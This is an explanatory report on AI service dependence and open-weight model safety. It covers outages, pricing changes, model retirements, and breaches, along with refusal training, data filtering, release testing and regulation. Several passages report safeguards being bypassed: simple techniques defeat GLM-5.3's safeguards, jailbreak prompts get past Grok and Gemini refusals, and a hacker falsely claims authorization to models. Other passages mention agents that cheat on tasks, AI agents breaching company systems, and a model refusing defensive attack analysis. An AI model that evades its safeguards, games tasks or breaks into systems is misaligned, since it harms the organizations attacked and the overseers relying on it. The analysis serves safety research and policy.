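| November 12–13, 2026 | Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 | 24 hours 37 minutes | Fault at Microsoft |

The April outage, which Anthropic recorded in *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026), also affected its separate service for governments. A customer with accounts on two of Anthropic's products would therefore have had no backup that day.

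In the November case the model was still running, but Anthropic reported that most requests involving users' Microsoft email or calendars failed while Microsoft restarted its servers. A local agent connected to the same mailbox would probably have had similar trouble, so running a model at home protects only the work done on the user's own machine.

Claude's outages were fairly frequent in 2026. On June 10, Anthropic put its chat service's uptime over the previous 90 days at 98.82%, or about 25 hours of downtime. By August 26, it put the 90-day figure at 99.36%, or about 14 hours of downtime. The API's uptime was slightly higher in both periods, at 99.17% and 99.46%.

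Estimates of ChatGPT's downtime differ by source. OpenAI reported 99.91% uptime from December 2025 to March 2026, which would mean about 8 hours of downtime over a full year. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies partly on user complaints, counted 22 incidents and about 22.5 hours of downtime in the 12 months to September 3, 2026. The two figures cover different periods and use different methods. OpenAI averages across 12 components, all its subscription levels and every model, and warns that an individual customer's experience may vary. A tracker based on complaints may count an hour as downtime even if most users noticed no problem.

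### Withdrawn access and higher prices

A host can also keep its service running but change who may use it, or on what terms. Many people ran the assistant program OpenClaw on Claude through a flat-rate subscription. An agent that works around the clock uses far more tokens than a person typing into a chat window, and under a flat rate Anthropic bore the extra cost.

Late on Friday, April 3, 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced on X that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that people could still use Claude in these tools but had to pay by usage. The Next Web dates the change to April 4, while The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) dates it to April 5. Either way, users had less than two days' notice. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's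 subscription.

The Next Web reports that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher, which would be $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan. Only people who had been getting a great deal of work out of a cheap plan would face an increase that large. OpenClaw's creator called the change a betrayal of open-source developers, but he had joined Anthropic's rival OpenAI in February. Anthropic had a reasonable commercial case for ending a subsidy, but the short notice is harder to defend because some users had built their daily work around the old price.

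Those users could have switched OpenClaw to another model. But in the OpenJarvis experiments, a small local model came close to Claude on everyday tasks only after the researchers rewrote its instructions and tool descriptions, which few people could do at such short notice.

*Data Gravity*, a 2026 blog post on dependence on AI providers, describes how developers become tied to one provider. At first, a developer can switch by changing a web address and an access key. Then the developer writes code to handle the provider's error messages and usage limits, and tests that expect answers in its format. Later the developer may train a custom version of the provider's model, or store documents in a numerical form that only that provider's software can search. Eventually the product's quality depends on the provider's model, and switching would make the product worse.

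The post's remedy is to keep test questions, training examples and tool descriptions in formats that any model can use. This would make switching providers faster, but OpenClaw's users would have faced the higher price anyway if they still needed a model as good as Claude.

A mistaken ban for misuse can have the same effect on a single customer, who would lose the service until someone at the host heard the appeal.

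### Changed and retired models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the way GPT-4o talked and others because their work depended on it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but with about 800 million weekly users, that could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

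A new model may score higher on benchmarks and still handle a particular prompt worse, as happened to the Reddit member whose ChatGPT prompts kept breaking after updates. A law firm that has spent months refining its instructions for contract summaries would have to recheck them all when the model changed. Because OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights, nobody else could offer the model to users who wanted to keep it.

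Hosts can also change the software around a model without telling anyone. According to *Data Gravity*, security researchers found in July 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had contained hidden code since April. The code checked whether a user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether its traffic passed through certain Chinese companies' networks, and invisibly marked the result in the instructions sent to the model. Anthropic described this as an experiment against distillation. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool.

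Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, so outsiders could find the hidden check. They could not have inspected a similar check on Anthropic's servers.

### Security breaches

A backup helps during an outage but cannot retrieve data that an intruder has copied. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records, internal messages and some customers' contact and account details (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic said that they did not reach conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

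Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary that appears to be machine-written, reports that Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed off the access that day.

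Customers can take some reassurance that the systems holding conversations were apparently separate from the ones Cathedral entered. But Cathedral, which was looking for weaknesses to report, needed only half a day. A criminal group could have used the customer list to send convincing emails impersonating Anthropic. If intruders reached a host's conversations, the damage would depend on how much text the host had kept, which is another reason for firms to ask for zero data retention.

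### How much a second host helps

The usual protection against outages is a second host. How much it helps depends on whether the two hosts fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours. If each host is up 99.5% of the time, close to the August figure for Anthropic's API, the expected downtime is:

- one host: 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours
- two independent hosts, both down: 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes
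- two hosts that share a component down 0.1% of the time: 0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours, plus a few minutes when both fail separately

If two hosts share a component that is down only 0.1% of the time, both hosts are unavailable at once for about 40 times as long as they would be otherwise. A figure of 0.1% is realistic, since Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 alone lasted 0.06% of a year.

The September outages are a useful test of whether hosts fail independently. OpenAI's routing error began after the problems at the other two companies and ended before either had recovered, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. All three services therefore had problems at once for 34 minutes. If three hosts were each up 99.5% of the time and failed independently, they would all be down together for about four seconds a year, and it would take more than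 500 years for that to add up to 34 minutes.

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" after the outage. The company did not name them, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic was one of them. Anthropic also uses several other suppliers.

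OpenAI's failure is more likely to have been a coincidence. If the Claude and Grok outages were one event, the overlap with OpenAI's outage is like two independent hosts failing together. Two such hosts would be expected to be down at the same time for 13 minutes a year, which adds up to 34 minutes in under three years, so an overlap of this length is not very surprising. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, does not support this, but such overloading is a real danger in principle, because the second host is most likely to be overloaded when the first host's customers need it.

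Duke University offered its staff and students both Claude and OpenAI's models as a precaution. Its service notice, *AI* (2026), shows that both services were disrupted on September 3. Claude recovered first, so having a second service shortened the time without any model, but by less than would be expected if the two hosts failed independently.

Customers can also create a shared point of failure themselves. A firm that reaches two hosts through one commercial router loses access to both when the router fails. It also loses access when its own internet connection fails, however many hosts it uses.

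### Choosing a backup

A local model avoids most of these shared components, so it can be a good backup even if it is unreliable. Suppose the law firm's laptop is unavailable 2% of the time, four times as often as the host. If the two fail independently, the firm would have neither for about 53 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.02 × 8,760 hours), compared with the 9 hours for two professional hosts that share a component.

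The drawback of switching to a local model during an outage is lower-quality work. On ordinary chat prompts in the Stanford tests, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card succeeded about 86% as often as the best closed model. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, the local model succeeded about a third as often as the hosted one. For a long task, it would often be better to wait an hour for the host to recover than to have a local agent do the work badly.

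A local backup may also cost more than it saves. If outages were spread evenly over the year, only about 10 of the 44 hours would fall within a 2,000-hour working year. To break even, a $2,500 graphics card that lasted three years would have to save the firm about $83 for each of those hours. A backup is easily worth that to a lawyer with a filing deadline, but less so to someone who can do other work until the service returns. A firm that already runs a local model for confidential contracts gets the backup at no extra cost.

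The other option is to use an open-weight model that several companies host. The model should respond to prompts in much the same way on each host, so the firm would not need to rewrite its prompts when it switches. The firm should still test each host, because some introduce small faults or use compressed versions of the model. The table compares the three kinds of backup across all four failures.

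| Backup | Outage | Lost access or higher price | Changed or retired model | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second company's closed model | Works if the companies share no failed component | Works, but the second company can change its terms too | Prompts need new tests on a different model | One more company could leak the text |
| An open-weight model from several hosts | Works if the hosts share no failed component | Customers can move to another host with the same weights | Customers can keep the weights and rent a server | Each host that receives text could leak it |
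| A local model | Works without a network | No host can end access | The model stays the same until its user replaces it | No host holds the text, but the firm must secure its own machines |

Using a second host protects the firm against outages but makes a leak more likely. Whether the firm splits its contracts between the two hosts or switches to the second only when the first fails, more companies end up holding its text. If each host has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 2% with two hosts, although each leak might expose fewer documents. A local backup also protects against outages, without adding to this risk.

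The firm would probably do best with a local model for its confidential contracts and a hosted one for the rest, since the local model could also take over short jobs in an outage. A company that runs thousands of agents could instead use a closed model for the hardest work and prepare an open-weight model from two hosts as a substitute, provided that it checks which clouds and data centers those hosts use. It would also need to practice the switch, because an untested backup may fail due to an expired key or an instruction that the second model follows incorrectly.

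### One switch for every user

Because many people depend on the same few hosts, a single failure can affect all of a host's users, but the host can also correct a mistake for all of them at once. OpenAI fixed its routing error without users having to install anything, whereas a fault in local software lasts until each owner updates it. Anthropic ended one way of using Claude over a weekend, and it could act as quickly if it found that people were using a model for serious harm.

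Good backups weaken a host's power to stop a dangerous model by shutting it down. A customer's router might treat the shutdown as an ordinary outage and send the work elsewhere. If the backup were a different closed model, its host would have its own safeguards and could also refuse the work. But the router could also switch to the same open-weight model on another host, which would restore the model that the first host had tried to stop.

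## Where safety measures can be applied, and for how long

One host's refusal achieves little if the customer's router can send the blocked request to another copy of the same model. Other people can intervene too, from the developer who chooses the training data to the administrator of the laptop that sends the request. Their measures cover different combinations of the law firm's four arrangements, and only some of the measures can still be improved once the weights are public.

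### Seven points of intervention

The table follows a model from its training to its use.

| Point | What somebody can do there | Arrangements in which it works | Can it change after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and training | Leave out hazardous text; teach the model to refuse | All four, though anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model | Only in new versions; old open-weight copies stay as they are |
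| Release decision | Test the model, delay it, limit who gets it or keep it closed | All four | Developers can widen access later but cannot take back public weights |
| Download site | Require an account, label a file or remove it | Own device, rented server, third-party host | Yes, for new downloads |
| Host | Screen and refuse requests; ban customers | Third-party host, closed model | Yes, for all customers at once |
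| Cloud provider | Check who rents a server; switch it off | Rented server, and any host that rents its machines | Yes, but usually only for a whole server or account |
| Application | Limit an agent's tools, ask before risky steps, keep logs | All four, while the user keeps that application | Through updates, if the user installs them |
| User's device | Block software or network access | Mainly own device | Yes, by whoever administers the device |

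Only the measures in the first two rows affect a hostile user who already has a copy of a model and runs it on private hardware, and the developer cannot revise them for that copy. The measures in the lower rows are easier to change, but they depend on the user staying with a particular company or program.

### Refusals in a downloaded model

A safeguard meant to work on a laptop has to be in the weights. Most developers rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

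The US government's results for the same model were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking, even when the testers added publicly known prompts designed to get past refusals. But it never refused on ten longer tasks to build a working attack from a known software flaw. The difference is probably mostly because the 30 requests all stated a malicious purpose and the ten tasks did not. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like the ten. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

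CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on. Part of the difference in results therefore comes from safeguards that run on a host's servers and cannot be part of a downloaded file. The test is a fair comparison of what users of each model would encounter, though it compares refusal training poorly.

Z.ai announced stronger protections for the next version, GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Only the training is part of the weights. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but AISI also reports that safeguards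 did little to hinder its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Closed models have weak safeguards too, though their developers can fix the hosted versions. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of prompts that got past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any subject. The developer's effort on safety also matters, whether or not the weights are public. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a December comparison of how models behave as agents. But on the tracker's measure of how often agents cheat on their tasks, the two worst models were closed ones, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

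### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025):

1. They used automated filters to find and remove documents related to biological threats from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost.
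2. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set.
3. They compared the models on questions about hazardous biology and on general tests.
4. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, to see how much retraining the safeguard could withstand.

The filtered models did far worse than unfiltered ones on the hazardous questions and about as well on everything else. They withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

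This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after a model is downloaded. To restore the filtered knowledge, someone has to collect the right text, pay for retraining, and know enough to tell whether the result is correct. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in their prompts, so an agent that can search the web might find some of what its developer left out.

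The experiment also used much smaller models than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many. A model that large might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it has learned, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

Filters also misclassify some of the billions of documents they sort. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tests a method designed to tolerate some of these errors. The method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate group of parameters, then deletes that group. When it was used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as it did with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The model had only 254 million parameters, so the method needs larger experiments before anyone relies on it.

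Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good emails and programs, but the knowledge a model needs to find a flaw in a program is largely the same knowledge it needs to fix one. Filtering the original training text would also probably not have kept the new cyber skills out of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and added those skills through longer and more varied training on tasks. Z.ai could have left out some of the tasks, but the model would probably have been worse at ordinary programming as well.

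AISI researchers helped write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering data and making models resistant to retraining to tracking what happens to models after release. One problem is how to test a model that strangers will modify, since ordinary safety tests are run on the version the developer publishes and an attacker may remove the safeguards. AISI says no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could reduce the risk considerably.

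### The release decision

Because developers cannot recall public weights, the most important test is the one they do before publishing them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in hazardous biology and hacking, to try to anticipate modified versions. The copy was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and OpenAI used this result in deciding to publish the weights. If such a test finds a serious danger, the developer can still keep the model closed.

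Outside institutes can also test a model before its weights come out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part tested the model on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

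On the simulated corporate network from AISI's earlier tests, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, if someone gave it initial access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes finished this work before the planned release, but neither had the power to make Moonshot keep the weights private.

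Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, announcing on August 14 that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them.

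*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can enforce this restriction only on its own servers. The two weeks gave its partners time to test the model, but were probably too short for software makers to fix many of the flaws the model could find.

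### Measures that still work after publication

A download site can take down a dangerous model only after noticing it. Hugging Face held 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 54,500 hours, which is a year's work for 27 people. A site therefore has to concentrate on complaints and on the most capable models. Removing a file stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies, which their owners can post elsewhere.

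Third-party hosts can screen requests to any open-weight model they serve, whether or not its developer added safeguards. Screening is getting cheaper. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host that screens requests may lose some customers to one that doesn't, so voluntary screening works best when most large hosts adopt it.

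Cloud companies can see less. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up 320 GB, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB processors. An attacker renting that server may look to the cloud company like any other small business. Training a frontier model is much easier to notice because it takes thousands of processors for weeks or months. Identity checks could help investigators trace an attacker afterwards, unless the attacker uses a stolen account. They would not have identified UNC6508, the espionage group that apparently installed a model inside its victims' cloud systems, because the paying customers were the victims.

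Controls in the application matter most for organizations that want to use a model safely. A coding harness can keep an agent inside one folder or ask a person to approve each command. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organizations running the model themselves have to handle access controls, logging and monitoring. The law firm could do this for its own staff, and it would know far better than a host which requests were normal. A criminal can use an application without these controls.

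On a personal device, the owner usually makes the rules. Makers of chips or operating systems could in principle block certain models, but they would have to check what people run on their own computers. Doing so would remove much of the privacy and control that lead people to choose local models.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law for open-weight developers. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers who publish weights under a free and open license are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against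 theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

The threshold could miss some capable models. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 55 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A model with as many active parameters as Amazon's Ergo would therefore reach the threshold only after training on about 30 trillion tokens, not counting later practice on tasks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not delete the copies on people's computers. Open-weight developers may also struggle to report incidents, since they learn of an incident only if somebody tells them.

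Under the AI Act, a host that serves an unmodified open-weight model does not take on the developer's duties, though it may if it retrains the model heavily. The Act also requires a company that offers a chatbot to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give people a way to report illegal content, but it is unclear when a model file would count as illegal. Neither law makes a cloud company check what a customer's private model is doing.

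In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary testing. A June 2026 executive order led to a framework under which developers submit their most capable models for government tests before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models from American companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

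The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the government can still ask a closed developer to correct a model after release. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models may carry a higher risk, but according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), he wants tests for all powerful models. The economic argument for the exemption is better, because the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese and a burden on American developers alone could increase China's lead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Grants for safety research could address both concerns, since a government can attach safety conditions to a grant more easily than to a model downloaded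 from a foreign company.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, whether or not their models' weights were public. Z.ai, which develops one of the most capable open-weight models, would fall well below that threshold, since CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, but the administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. Federal law requires hosts to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not generally require them to search for misuse.

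China's rules apply mainly to services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to control illegal content and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. The rules cover a Chinese host with a public chatbot more clearly than a developer who posts weights for users abroad. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web, sees the rules as aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and its delay of GLM-5.3 appears to have been its own choice.

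Legal duties are lightest for the models that are hardest to correct, partly because lawmakers wanted to protect open research and smaller companies. Another reason is that regulators find it easier to supervise a service with a known operator than a file with unknown owners.

### The argument that the gap buys time

The capability gap can also give defenders time. If dangerous abilities appear first in hosted models, the hosts can limit who uses them, and defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model gives everyone the same abilities. The fixes protect against attackers in all four arrangements, including an attacker running a private copy on a laptop.

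Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general sale. Selected organizations received it through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. The public can use Fable 5, and vetted organizations can use Mythos 5. Anthropic can control who uses each version only because it keeps the weights.

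OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program relies more on verifying individual customers. People who show they do legitimate security work get models that refuse less. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI made one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and permissive, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Verification can give many more defenders access than a short list of partners can, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in.

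GLM-5.3's weights became public around late August, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Vonk's summary of Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on V8 in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a harder test on 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on that test.

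By then the best closed models had improved. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. Defenders with Mythos 5 therefore kept some advantage, but the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview were available to anyone with a suitable server.

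The change was sudden. Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of any target in the V8 test that UK AISI and CAISI published on July 23, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. An average lag therefore doesn't reliably predict when a particular window will close.

### How much preparation fits in the gap

AISI calls its estimated lag of four to seven months a short window for defenders. How much they can do in that time depends on how long repairs take:

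last useful day to find a flaw = length of the window − time to write the fix − time to install it

Suppose software makers need 60 days to fix a flaw and users take 45 days to install the update. With the 143-day window for Mythos Preview, defenders would have to find a flaw within the first 38 days for most users to be protected before the window closes. A four-month window would leave 17 days to find it, and a seven-month window would leave 108. Because fixing the flaw and installing the update take 105 days regardless of the window's length, a modest change in that length makes a large difference to the time left for finding flaws.

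Delays in installing updates are especially dangerous because an update can show attackers where the flaw was. Chmura expected AI to increase attacks on known flaws that users had not yet patched. CAISI's V8 test measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw when given both the flawed software and the fix. Finding more flaws can therefore leave some users less safe if fixes come out faster than people install them.

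Glasswing's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing them seems to have gone much more slowly. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, although the ledger may be out of date and maintainers may have started with the most serious flaws. Paying more people to write and test fixes would probably have been a better use of the time than finding another thousand flaws.

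The same gap is less useful in fields where defenses take longer to build. A company can distribute a software update in days, but a country might need years to stockpile medical equipment or build better systems for detecting outbreaks. A lead of four to seven months would leave time for very little of that work. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models may therefore be more valuable for biology. Such filtering is less promising for cybersecurity, where a short delay is more useful.

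### The case that restriction is pointless

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that open-weight models already help skilled attackers work faster, that they are improving quickly, and that the safeguards on closed models do not reliably stop criminals. He concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos at home, and focus on securing computer systems.

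Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker was not very skilled, and left his own résumé on a server he used for attacks. He told the models that the companies had authorized his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren believes that a local Qwen 3.6 model could now automate the attacks to the same degree.

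The case is strong evidence against relying on a model to judge its user's intentions from a conversation. It is much weaker evidence against restricted access, because the two models were available to any customer. Uren himself says that telling an attack from an authorized test requires knowing who the user is and what they intend. Vetting is an attempt to find that out before giving someone the model. The hacker would have found it much harder to get into Glasswing than to lie to a chatbot.

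Uren's forecast of Mythos-level models on a desk is also premature. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs 160 GB for its weights alone, enough to fill five 32 GB gaming cards. This hardly hinders a criminal group that can rent a server, but for now it keeps most casual users from running the model.

Saxe raises a more difficult objection in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single hard task, such as finding a new browser flaw, holds back most cybercrime, and that criminals could gain more from a private agent that does many routine jobs fairly well. If he is right, models crossed the important threshold with GLM-5.2 or earlier, and restricting Mythos could not have prevented that. Some security work doesn't depend on the best model either. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security company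 Aisle says its own system beats Mythos on several tests.

Restriction also hurts defenders who are not on the list. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. A request to analyze an attack can look much like a request to prepare one. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a large open-weight model at short notice, but a hospital in the same position probably would not have them.

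Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. They are partly talking about different defenders. A technology company with its own security team can benefit from an open model almost as quickly as an attacker can. An organization that waits for suppliers to update its equipment benefits more from a delay.

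AISI and Uren both support the most important practical step, improving security quickly. They disagree mainly about whether a few months' delay is worth restricting the models. The evidence from 2026 supports AISI more than Uren on the hardest attacks, because vetted defenders had Mythos Preview for months before the public had anything comparable. It supports Uren on routine crime, for which existing open-weight models are good enough. The fixes that nobody made in those months weaken the case for restriction but are also a reason to fund maintainers better.

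Defenders can also renew their lead. If vetted defenders always have a stronger model than the public does, they can look for new flaws while attackers become able to find the previous ones. This works only if defenders keep their access and their lead remains at least as long as repairs take.

### If the strongest models stay inside the labs

In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies have models much more capable than the ones they sell. Keeping such a model private would prevent customers from misusing it, but an employee or a thief who copied the weights still could. The model could also do harm through its own actions, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

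Outside defenders would lose their head start unless the labs continued to share the models through programs like Glasswing. They might not know that a dangerous ability existed, because the public tests used to estimate the preparation window compare open-weight models with closed ones that outsiders can use. If the first model with a new ability never left the lab, the window would begin without anyone outside noticing.

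Internal use would also affect where ordinary users go. If the best public closed models stopped improving and open-weight models kept up their pace, the general gap between them would close in about three months by Raschka's measure, and the cybersecurity gap in six to seven months by the lag Barry found. Progress might be slower in practice, because open-weight developers could no longer learn from the newest closed models' answers. But if the gap did close, users with long and valuable tasks would have less reason to send them to a host that monitors use, and some would choose local models for privacy or price. A policy that kept the strongest models away from criminals could therefore leave hosts with less oversight of how people use slightly weaker models.

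Labs could reduce both problems by letting AISI and CAISI test their internal models and sharing the results with defenders. They could also release weaker versions with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so hosted services keep some of their advantage.
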